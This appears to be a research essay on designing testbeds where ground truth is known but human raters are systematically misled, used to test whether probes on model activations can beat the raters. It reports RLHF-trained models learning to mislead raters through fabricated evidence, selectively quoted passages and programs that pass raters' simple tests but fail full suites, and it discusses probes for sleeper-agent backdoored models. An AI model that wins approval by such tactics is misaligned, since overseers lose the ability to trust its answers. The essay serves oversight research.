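# Building testbeds where ground truth is known but raters are systematically misled

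## What these testbeds compare and how the results are scored

People who train AI systems often let human raters decide which answers count as correct, but on some kinds of question raters are consistently wrong in the same direction. A testbed for this problem is a set of questions to which the experimenter knows the right answers and on which raters make predictable mistakes. The experimenter computes a score from an AI model's internals and checks, question by question, whether it is right where the raters are wrong.

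### How human labels train AI systems

A large language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it reproduces whatever patterns its training text contains, including harmful and biased ones. Developers usually correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, raters rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion. Second, if more than one rater judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the result to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output based on what the raters preferred. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce outputs that score higher. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, and if they tended to reward a certain kind of wrong answer,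 the reward model will tend to do the same.

Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own views to new cases, raters who have some authority as representatives of the public, and raters who provide evidence about facts. Only raters of the third kind can make mistakes that an answer key can reveal, such as accepting a program that crashes. A preference for a warmer tone can't be checked this way.

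Human ratings are still used in developing the most advanced models. Anthropic's published description of its model Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by the document tracker ConductAtlas, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of contracted workers. AI models now produce some labels instead. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model generates preference labels from written principles. AI raters can also make consistent mistakes, so replacing human raters with them does not remove the problem.

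The worry is greatest for work that people judge badly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that do safety research, much of which has no clear test of success. They argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors reviewers are least likely to catch, because the training penalises only the errors they notice. They don't measure this effect, but their argument explains why an independent check on the raters would be worth having.

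### Internal signals and probes

One candidate for such a check is an internal signal, meaning any score computed from a language model's activations rather than from its answer. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes text. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property such as "this statement is true".

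*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests a very simple probe, among other methods. The experimenter collects statements labelled true or false, records the activations for each at one layer, and averages the two groups separately. The difference between the averages gives a direction, w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average for true statements and μ₀ the average for false ones. A new statement with activations x is scored by the inner product w·x, which is higher the further x lies along the direction from "false" to "true".

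Such a score may be right where people are wrong because a model can have information that they lack. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a thief is going to tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To predict the footage correctly, the system must in some way represent the tampering. A person who sees only the footage will judge the diamond safe, even though the computation that produced the prediction contains the information that it is gone.

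Experiments also support the weaker idea that activations can hold more information than a model's answers show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions (who wrote this book, who married this person) to three openly available models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then compared how well different methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. Some methods used only outward behaviour, such as the probability the model gave to an answer, or the probability of the word "True" when the researchers asked it to check one. The internal method used a linear classifier trained on activations. It ranked more pairs of right and wrong answers correctly in all three models, with an average relative advantage of 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer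 above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries.

That is a good reason to look inside the model, but not yet a reason to trust a probe over a rater. Gekhman and colleagues trained their classifier on answers marked against a reliable key, and no misled raters took part. Someone who needs a probe because the labels are bad has less reliable data to train it on.

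### What to record for each item

A testbed needs four records for every item. The gold label is the answer the experimenter treats as correct, which may come from running a program against tests or from an expert. The rater's label is the decision made by the human judge or whatever stands in for one. The model's stated answer is its output when asked directly. The internal signal is the probe's score. Three made-up items show how these records can disagree. In each, the statement to be judged is "this program sorts every list correctly".

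| Program | Gold label | Rater's label | Model's stated answer | Internal signal (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses repeated entries | false | true | true | 0.2 |
| Correct, but oddly written | true | false | true | 0.8 |
| Crashes on every list | false | false | false | 0.1 |

In the top row, the rater tried a few lists, none with a repeated entry, and accepted the statement. The model's stated answer was also wrong, and only the internal signal gave the statement a low score. In the middle row, the stated answer was already right, so the probe added nothing. The stated answer needs its own column because a signal can be more accurate than the raters and still only match the model's own reply. That result is evidence that the model is better than the raters, and a reason to ask it, but it isn't evidence that looking at activations helps.

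The records must also cover the same items. If an experimenter knows only that raters score 70% on one set of questions and a probe scores 80% on another, they cannot tell whether the probe corrects the raters' mistakes or repeats most of them.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Taking a majority vote can correct some rater mistakes, but adding raters makes the label less reliable when a question misleads most of them. If each rater has a 70% chance of judging a question correctly and the raters err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. If the question instead misleads 70% of people, each rater has a 30% chance of being right, so a majority of three is right 22% of the time and a majority of eleven only 8%.

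Training works in a similar way even when each item has a single rater, because the model pools what it learns from similar items. If labels flip at random, and less than half the time, the correct label is still the most common one for every kind of item, so predicting it is still the best strategy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels random picked the better response in about 80% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. With three quarters of the labels random, it still picked the better response in 72% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, only when every label was random.

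Systematic errors behave differently because something about the item predicts them, and whatever predicts them is there for the model to learn. The mathematics of reward models makes this plain. Most of them rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ depends on the difference between their scores r:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

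Suppose 70% of raters prefer a wrong answer to a right one because the wrong one sounds more confident. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With ten times as many labels, the estimate of this gap would be more precise, but the wrong answer would still be ahead.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same distinction in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which offers a hypothesis about how stressful working conditions affect raters and a plan for testing it, but no results. They note that if stress pushes different raters in different directions, its effects act like noise and fade as labels accumulate. If it pushes most raters the same way for a long period, the shift survives averaging even when the raters work independently, and the reward model learns it.

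*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) observes that many methods for handling label noise assume random flips, but people's errors are structured and predictable. A training method that copes with 30% random flips may fail badly when people are wrong 30% of the time for one shared reason. So an experimenter cannot build one of these testbeds by flipping some correct labels at random.

### Tracking the truth or predicting the rater

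Even a probe that fits its training labels perfectly may have learned the wrong thing. To illustrate this, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine adding a component called a "reporter" to the system in their vault example and training it on human-labelled examples to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Training could produce a "direct translator", which answers using the system's information about the vault, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as the answer.

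The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on every question that the humans labelled correctly, so those examples don't favour either one. Where the humans made a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and so fits the labels better. Training therefore favours the human simulator, the unwanted reporter, when some labels are wrong, and favours neither reporter when all the labels are correct.

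Christiano and colleagues were less concerned about mistaken labels than about the possibility that the human simulator could emerge even from flawless data. They thought several remedies for mistaken labels looked promising, such as penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. They also mention that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, put more weight on mistaken labels.

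*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems for both halves of the argument. Its example is a model trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer, and later applied to code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer's training mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable model ends up predicting what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such a model. "Sufficiently capable" here means behaving optimally under every change of circumstances, which no existing system does. The second theorem covers only training methods that cannot choose between models equally good at the task, so it might not apply to methods that look at a model's internals.

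A probe looks at internals, but the ambiguity remains because the probe has to be fitted to labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, argues, for a closely related case, that if two quantities agree on every item used for fitting, the data cannot show which of them the probe measures. Truth and the rater's opinion differ only on the rater-error subset, the items where the rater's label differs from the gold label, so the two explanations have to be compared there.

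### A worked example

In a hypothetical testbed of 1,000 yes/no questions, raters get 700 right and 300 wrong. The experimenter converts the scores from two internal signals, A and B, into yes/no answers, and 800 of each signal's answers are correct.

| | Right on the 300 rater errors | Right on the other 700 | Right overall | Agrees with the raters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 240 (80%) | 560 (80%) | 800 (80%) | 620 |
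| Signal B | 100 (33%) | 700 (100%) | 800 (80%) | 900 |

Overall accuracy cannot tell them apart. On the rater-error subset the figures are 80% and 33%. Signal A is as accurate where the raters fail as where they succeed, which is what one would expect of a score that has nothing to do with the raters. Signal B matches the raters on nine questions in ten, and each of its 200 mistakes is one that the raters made too. (On a yes/no question there is only one way to be wrong, so a signal that errs on the same question as the rater must agree with the rater.)

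Accuracy on the items raters get wrong should be reported alongside accuracy on the rest, because a high score on the raters' errors alone isn't evidence of knowledge. A signal that always contradicted the raters would score 100% on their errors and 0% on the rest, while a signal that predicted the raters' answers would score 0% and 100%.

Signal B also has some value. It disagrees with the raters 100 times and is right every time, while Signal A disagrees with them 380 times and is right 240 times. B is better for getting a short list of sure corrections, and A is better for finding most of the raters' mistakes if checking 380 answers is feasible. But a model trained on B's verdicts would receive 200 of the raters' 300 mistakes as correct answers, and could learn any pattern in them. A's verdicts pass on only 60 of those mistakes but add 140 new ones, and the harm from the new ones depends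 on whether they are random.

The size of the subset also matters. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points when measured on 300 rater errors, but about 7 when measured on 30. If raters seldom err on a testbed, it will be hard to tell signals apart unless their accuracies are very different.

### AUROC and the false positive rate

Turning a probe's score into a yes or no requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can make the probe look better or worse. Researchers often avoid this choice by reporting the AUROC, the chance that a random true item scores higher than a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one true and one false statement, and the true statement scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair would count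 as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all doesn't change the AUROC.

A score with an AUROC near 0 is still informative. Jayabahu points out that reversing a score changes its AUROC from a to 1 − a, so a score with an AUROC of 0.02 ranks the items almost perfectly, but in reverse order. On the rater-error subset of a yes/no task, the rater's label is always the opposite of the gold label, so an AUROC near 1 means that the signal follows the truth and one near 0 means that it follows the raters. Mallen and colleagues scored their probes this way, on the items where the correct labels and a set of deliberately wrong ones disagreed.

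An AUROC needs both true and false items. If raters err only by accepting bad answers, every item in the rater-error subset is false, so there are no true-false pairs to compare and the AUROC is undefined. The experimenter must then either use accuracy at a cut-off chosen beforehand or compare the wrongly accepted answers with correct answers from outside the subset.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. Suppose 80 of 200 programs are faulty, and raters accept 20 of the faulty ones and reject 10 of the 120 good ones. They have made 30 mistakes in 200 judgements, an error rate of 15%, but their false positive rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If a better model writes the programs, so that only 40 are faulty, and the raters again accept 20 faulty ones and reject 10 good ones, the error rate is still 15% but the false positive rate doubles to 50%.

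Comparing the rate before and after training takes some care because the two models may fail on different questions, and some failures are harder to spot than others. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) therefore computes the rate only on questions that both models got wrong.

### What a signal no better than the raters can add

Mallen and colleagues note that a signal only as accurate as the raters can still help, provided that its errors do not tend to fall on the same questions as theirs. In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose a signal C is right on 700, as many as the raters, with its correct answers spread evenly: 210 of the 300 questions the raters got wrong and 490 of the 700 they got right. C and the raters agree on 580 questions, and their shared answer is right on 490 of those, or 84%. The 420 questions on which they disagree include 210 of the raters'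 300 mistakes, whereas an expert who checked 420 questions at random would expect to find 126. If the expert settles the 420 disputed questions correctly, 910 of the 1,000 final answers are right.

If a signal were right on exactly the same 700 questions as the raters, it would never disagree with them, so the expert would have nothing to check.

### What a testbed has to get right

These scores depend on correct gold labels. If a gold label repeats the raters' mistake, the item drops out of the rater-error subset, and a signal that gets the item right is marked wrong. This is most likely to penalize the signals the experiment is meant to find, which are those that stay right when raters are misled.

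The rater errors also have to resemble those people make when judging real work. This is hard to combine with a known ground truth, because the questions that even experts get wrong have no reliable answer key. One solution is sandwiching, which means choosing tasks on which the model knows more than the raters but less than the experts who check the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used existing answer keys in place of the experts. Another solution is to do without human raters and train a model to give wrong answers when given a cue, as Mallen and colleagues did. The truth is then easy to know, but the experimenter has chosen the errors, and a probe that finds the truth despite them might not do so when people make the errors.

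Finally, the model's activations must plausibly contain the correct answer. If a probe scores 0.5 on the rater-error subset, the probe may be bad, or the activations may not contain the answer. Mallen and colleagues used a probe trained on the correct labels as a ceiling for the others. If even that probe fails on the items that fool the raters, another probe's failure on them is no evidence that the raters' mistakes caused it.

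## Reading comprehension under a time limit

A simple way to make raters err on questions with known answers is to give them too little time. Each rater gets a long passage, a question about it, and a model's answer with an argument for it. The rater then has a few minutes to decide whether the answer is right. The gold label comes from people who read the whole passage with no time limit. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the raters' extra mistakes come from what they had no time to read.

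### Building the QuALITY dataset

Several experiments of this kind took their material from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, most of them science fiction stories. The average text has 5,159 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), or roughly 4,000 words, and takes about a quarter of an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

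Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, who read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it with four options each. Writers earned a bonus for every question on which untimed readers agreed with their answer but most hurried readers got it wrong, so the dataset leans towards questions that are hard to answer in a hurry.

Three to five other people read the text without a time limit and answered its questions, which took them about an hour. Pang and colleagues combined these answers with the writer's own and took the majority choice as the gold label. They dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 88%. As a check, three new readers answered 367 of the remaining questions, and their majority matched the gold label on 93.5%. Researchers who reused 20 of the stories for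 a later benchmark, *L-Eval* (2023), found some annotation errors that they had to correct or delete.

Five more people answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and the options for as long as they liked, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Pang and colleagues marked a question as hard if most of the five got it wrong, which was the case for half of the questions (3,360). Across all questions, these readers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

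A hard question in this sense is not necessarily misleading. If five people guess among four options, three or more will be wrong about 90% of the time. So a question can count as hard because nobody found the right paragraph, with answers scattered across all the wrong options. Luck and skill in searching seem to matter a good deal. Untimed readers thought that 26% of the hard questions required a third of the text or more, compared with 22% of the easier ones. The hurried readers' accuracy also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last.

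There is some evidence, though, that hurried readers are drawn to the same wrong answers. Pang and colleagues trained a language model on the questions and options without the texts. It answered 43.3% of all questions correctly but only 38.2% of the hard half, which implies about 48% of the rest. Plausibility is a worse guide on the questions that hurried readers miss, as one would expect if people choose the answer that sounds plausible when they run out of time.

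### What too little time does to raters

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) cut the options to two, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. They used wrong answers that at least three of the five hurried readers had chosen, or that more than half of the untimed readers had named as the best distractor. The 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds per question and earned a 40-cent bonus for each correct choice. They saw either the text alone or the text with short extracts that professional writers had picked to support each answer, with or without a written argument for each side.

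On the questions whose wrong answer met both criteria, workers answered correctly 68.0% of the time with the text alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. The arguments didn't help, but they did little harm, even though half of them defended a wrong answer.

These figures are disappointing for anyone who wants systematic errors. Many of the wrong answers were included because most hurried readers had chosen them, but most of the new readers, who had twice the time and half the options, did not. Workers did make one consistent error, which was to favor answers with longer arguments. They were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, even though arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

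It is also unclear whether the time limit caused the mistakes. In pilots, accuracy was nearly the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and in the main experiment the median worker finished in about a minute. People who earn a few cents per task have a reason to hurry whatever the limit is. Parrish and colleagues concede that the limit makes the task "more artificial than we'd like".

A follow-up used better judges and a longer time limit. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 32 freelancers, kept the more accurate half and gave them five minutes per decision, with the option to abstain. Judges who saw the text and extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. When they also saw arguments for both sides, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%, but the difference was not statistically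 significant. A new pay scheme then made it worthwhile for judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong decisions fell to 13–14%, with or without the arguments.

So some of the mistakes that hurried people make are guesses, which they will withdraw if they are rewarded for it. A testbed of misled raters needs mistakes that people make with some confidence. A time limit alone produces too few of these, so the testbed must also include something that pushes raters towards the wrong answer.

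### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues had a language model choose between the right answer to a QuALITY question and the best distractor, and argue for its choice to raters. The raters saw this one argument and no rebuttal. The second half of the study is about programs and includes a test of a probe.

Wen and colleagues first taught Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier debate experiment. They then trained it by reinforcement learning twice, each time against a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on human verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see replies from two models and pick the better one.

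To measure the effect on people, they hired 45 freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. After ten practice items, they dismissed ten people whose accuracy was too low, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, so the remaining 35 were fairly careful. For each item, a rater had three minutes with the passage, the question, the two options and the model's answer and argument. A correct verdict earned $3 and any other verdict $1.50. Raters stated how confident they were that the answer was right, in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They didn't know whether an argument came from the model before or after its reinforcement learning, and nobody judged the same question twice.

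The trained models were barely more accurate than the original, but raters approved of their answers more often, by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 with the general one.

| Reward model | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

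The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model picked the same wrong answer both times, and the rise therefore comes from the arguments. The sample was designed to contain about 100 such questions in each setting, which gives each rate a standard error of around 5 percentage points. That is too small to explain a rise of 24 points.

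The rise also affects whether adding raters would help. Suppose that raters judge independently and are equally likely to accept any wrong answer. A majority vote of three would then accept 37% of wrong answers at a false positive rate of 41.0%, which is slightly better than a single rater, but 72% at a rate of 65.1%, which is worse.

Raters also failed to approve many right answers. The error rate was 58.5%, and if about half of the model's answers were right, raters must have failed to approve roughly half of those, with "unsure" counted as disapproval. Because raters made errors on both right and wrong answers, a testbed can compute an AUROC on the rater-error subset.

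Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The error rate rose for 71% of raters in the task-specific setting and 76% in the general one, so the result was not driven by a few gullible raters. Raters also used the full three minutes both before and after training, so laziness doesn't explain it. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the gold labels instead of for scoring well with a reward model. The model became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose far less.

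### How the arguments worked

The raters' explanations of their verdicts also show what convinced them. The model made up evidence before and after training, but before training this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with what looked like quotations from the text, full of figures on the economic benefits of open access. Wen and colleagues describe these as fabricated. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

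Another tactic was to quote the passage selectively. One question asked whether the Belphins, beings in a story, were robots or an alien race. The trained model wrongly answered that they were aliens and quoted lines from the story in support, and the rater thought it had provided the evidence needed. Raters also gave credit for consistency. Before training, the model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which exposed the error. After training, it argued for one answer throughout, and its mistakes in causal reasoning became harder to spot.

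The time limit matters more for some of these tactics than for others. A rater can expose an invented quotation in seconds by searching the passage for it. A genuine quotation taken out of context takes much longer to rebut, because the rater has to read enough of the story to find what contradicts it.

### A model that had not read the story

The raters' results are striking, but the training behind them had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the original code with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

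When they looked for a reason, they found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o, a more capable model, to compare the cut stories with the full ones. By its judgement, the cut version did not contain enough information to settle the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. (GPT-4o answered well over 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so its judgement is probably not far off.)

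The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the options, and the model's answer and argument, but no part of the story, so it could not be used to distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones. When neither the model nor the reward model can work out the answer, the model can learn little from training except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering rather than after, and their new prompts described a checker that marks which quotations match the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

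With so many changes at once, it is hard to say what each contributed. Chandna and colleagues ran one partial control: they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which is evidence against their statement that the original pattern was "entirely due" to the missing text. The new model or the new prompts must also have played a part, but Chandna and colleagues did not test which.

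They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which has the same fault in a worse form because it was not given the story even while it was learning from human verdicts. More importantly, they did not repeat the human study, so they did not measure how often raters would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. That rate could still be high, because the false positive rate counts only wrong answers, and a model that is right 72% of the time may be wrong mainly where the wrong answer is easy to defend.

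### Whether missing information makes the training realistic

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because people who supervise AI systems also work with limited information. The first author added that the human judges in an earlier debate experiment had not had access to the full story either. The task-specific reward model was trained on verdicts from that experiment.

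The reply is a partly reasonable defence of the reward model, since people do rate chatbot answers without looking anything up. But having no access to the story is different from having too little time with it. Crowd workers who had the story and 90 seconds were right on about 68% of two-option questions, so their approval still carried information about the truth. A reward model without the story has only the argument and the answer's plausibility to go by. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier experiment also had other ways of checking an argument, which this reward model lacked.

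The reply does not justify cutting the stories for the model in training. In this experiment the raters had the whole story and three minutes to look through it, while the model had been trained on only the opening tenth. This reverses sandwiching, because the raters were better informed than the model. Llama 2's context limit made some cutting unavoidable, but the code cut the stories to about an eighth of what the model could have read.

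Readers could hardly have spotted this themselves. A table in the original paper's appendix omits the passage from the inputs of both the reward model and the trained model, so it doesn't show that one of them saw part of the story and the other saw none.

### Fooled raters and ordinary training

The study aimed to show that hurried raters accept these wrong answers and that ordinary training produces them. The critique weakens only the second claim. The raters had the full passages and a financial incentive to be accurate, yet they accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. One study with 35 raters is not conclusive, but it is direct evidence that such arguments persuade careful people who have three minutes to judge them.

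The study is weak evidence about whether ordinary training leads to such arguments, because developers don't normally train a model on questions it has no means of answering. The rerun suggests that a model with the whole story can raise its reward by answering correctly, at least in one setting. Chandna and colleagues still consider the underlying risk plausible but think the original study probably exaggerates its size, which seems a fair reading of both experiments.

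A testbed doesn't need the second claim, because it only requires wrong answers that raters accept, whether or not they arose naturally. But the faulty training does affect which model to probe. The original model was not given the text needed to answer most of its training questions, so a probe's failure on that model would prove little.

### Restricting only the rater

Only the rater should be short of information, so the model that the experimenter probes should read the whole story. The experimenter can check that the model understood the story by asking it the questions with no argument attached. The experimenter can also fit a probe to the gold labels as a ceiling, as Mallen and colleagues did.

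The model that writes the misleading arguments can be different from the model being probed. An experimenter could take arguments that have already fooled raters, show them to the probed model along with the full story, and compute the internal signal from its activations. The rater and the probed model would then judge the same answer and argument, but only the rater would have to skim the story.

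If the experiment includes training, the reward model should also receive the story. It can still learn the raters' mistakes from the labels they gave under time pressure. Any preference for convincing wrong answers would then come from the raters' actual errors rather than from withholding the story.

Several raters should judge each item. An average false positive rate of 65% could mean that every wrong answer convinces 65% of people, or that 65% of the wrong answers convince everyone and the rest convince nobody. In the second case, taking a vote would not change the verdicts, and a reward model would learn the errors far more easily. Five verdicts per item, as in QuALITY's timed check, would begin to show which case is closer.

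## Programs with hidden bugs

Computer programs suit these testbeds because an experimenter can check whether a program works by running it on a list of inputs, called a test suite, and comparing each output with the correct one. How convincing the program looks doesn't affect the result. A person with ten minutes to judge the same program will usually try a few simple inputs, and can miss bugs that appear only on inputs few people think to try.

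### A bug that simple tests miss

Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list, using at least one number. Someone submits this Python function:

```python
def largest_sum(numbers):
    best = current = 0
    for n in numbers:
        current = max(0, current + n)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

A function meant to return the largest sum of one or more consecutive numbers in a list returns 6 for [1, 2, 3] and 5 for [4, −10, 5]. Both answers are right, and the second test looks careful because it includes a negative number. But for [−3, −1] the function returns 0, when the right answer is −1. The variable `best` starts at 0 and never falls below it, so the function fails whenever every number is negative. A second rater who chooses lists the same way will also miss the bug, but a test suite with one all-negative list will catch it.

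Programmers do miss errors of this kind. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge short checks, written by AI models, that were supposed to hold for whatever a function returned. In one of their examples, the function looks for two numbers closer together than some threshold. The check should have skipped only comparisons of a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, so it missed duplicates. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct checks but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. In a follow-up, ten participants thought aloud and often compared the check with the function's description clause by clause, which may explain why programmers miss clauses that read correctly but compute something else.

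Help from an AI reviewer does not necessarily make people better at finding serious bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but did not find a greater number of serious ones.

### Training a model to pass two tests

The programming half of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Wen and colleagues started with Deepseek-Coder-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it first to imitate the reference solutions and then by reinforcement learning.

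The researchers did not have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to replace the raters. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simpler if more of the starting model's programs could pass it.

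Wen and colleagues then hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, to judge the results, and kept 10 after a practice round. They dismissed people whose answers looked like they came from a chatbot or who tested the programs carelessly. The raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs.

Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the programs were correct, but the raters' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten raters made more errors on the trained model's programs, although they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. With only ten raters, the statistical evidence is weaker than in the reading experiment (p = 0.049, against 0.003).

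The raters' notes help explain the change. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. One program that did so passed only 26.8% of the full suite. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more branching, so raters relied more on tests. It made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one problem, a ticket clerk must give change to a queue of customers. The starting model's program looked up the two previous customers even when there weren't any, and the rater spotted this. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it avoided that mistake and passed five of the rater's tests.

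### Whether the raters were misled or guessing

The false positive rate of 47.9% is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, and the payments encouraged guessing. Raters earned $2 for answering "unsure", and a verdict given with 75% confidence paid $4 if right and $2 if wrong, so a rater with no idea lost nothing by guessing. The additional wrong approvals after training came mainly at 75% confidence.

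But coin tosses would not agree with each other, and the raters did. The correlation between two raters' verdicts was 0.63, while that between a rater's verdict and the full test suite was 0.49. If raters agreed only because each was tracking the truth, with unrelated mistakes, the correlation between two of them would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The much higher figure suggests that some wrong programs fooled most people and others fooled hardly anyone, which is what a testbed of systematic errors needs. (This is a rough calculation, since the figures may come from different sets of programs, and raters who agree with each other against an incomplete test suite may be right.)

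The two-test rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters', and Wen and colleagues cite this as evidence that the rule resembled human judgement. By the same reasoning, a rule that shared none of the raters' mistakes could reach at most 0.49, so this one probably shared some. But it was a fixed rule, and training on it is closer to training on an incomplete test suite than on human ratings.

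When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing every test, its programs became more accurate, and raters' confidence better predicted whether their verdicts were right. So the weakness of the two-test reward probably contributed to the misleading programs.

### Shortened problems and programs

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues found that the training code for this half of the study also cut off its inputs, keeping only the first 384 tokens of each problem. This removed part of the description in about 30% of cases. The code also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which they suggest may have encouraged denser programs that would be harder for people to read. They checked that the starting model's accuracy was similar to the published figure, but they did not retrain it with longer limits.

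The fault is less serious here than in the reading experiment. Most problems were complete, and the reward came from running the program, so the model could not earn it by sounding convincing. It could earn more by handling simple cases correctly. The limit on length could also explain the unreadable code, but not why that code passed the raters' tests. The missing text could still weaken a test of a probe, as in the reading experiment.

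### A probe that worked on a backdoored model

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect the wrong programs. They used a method that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had applied to a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in its prompt. The method reached an AUROC of 99.3% on that model.

The original probe needed only two short training texts. In both, a person asks an AI whether it is helpful, and the AI answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe's direction is the difference between the activations for the two texts. Wen and colleagues replaced this direction with a small neural network, tried many settings, including different layers of the model, and reported the best AUROC. The method still worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own trained model it was not much better than guessing.

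The result shows that success on a backdoored model does not guarantee success on ordinary mistakes. It is weaker evidence about whether a better internal signal could have worked, because the failure has at least three possible causes.

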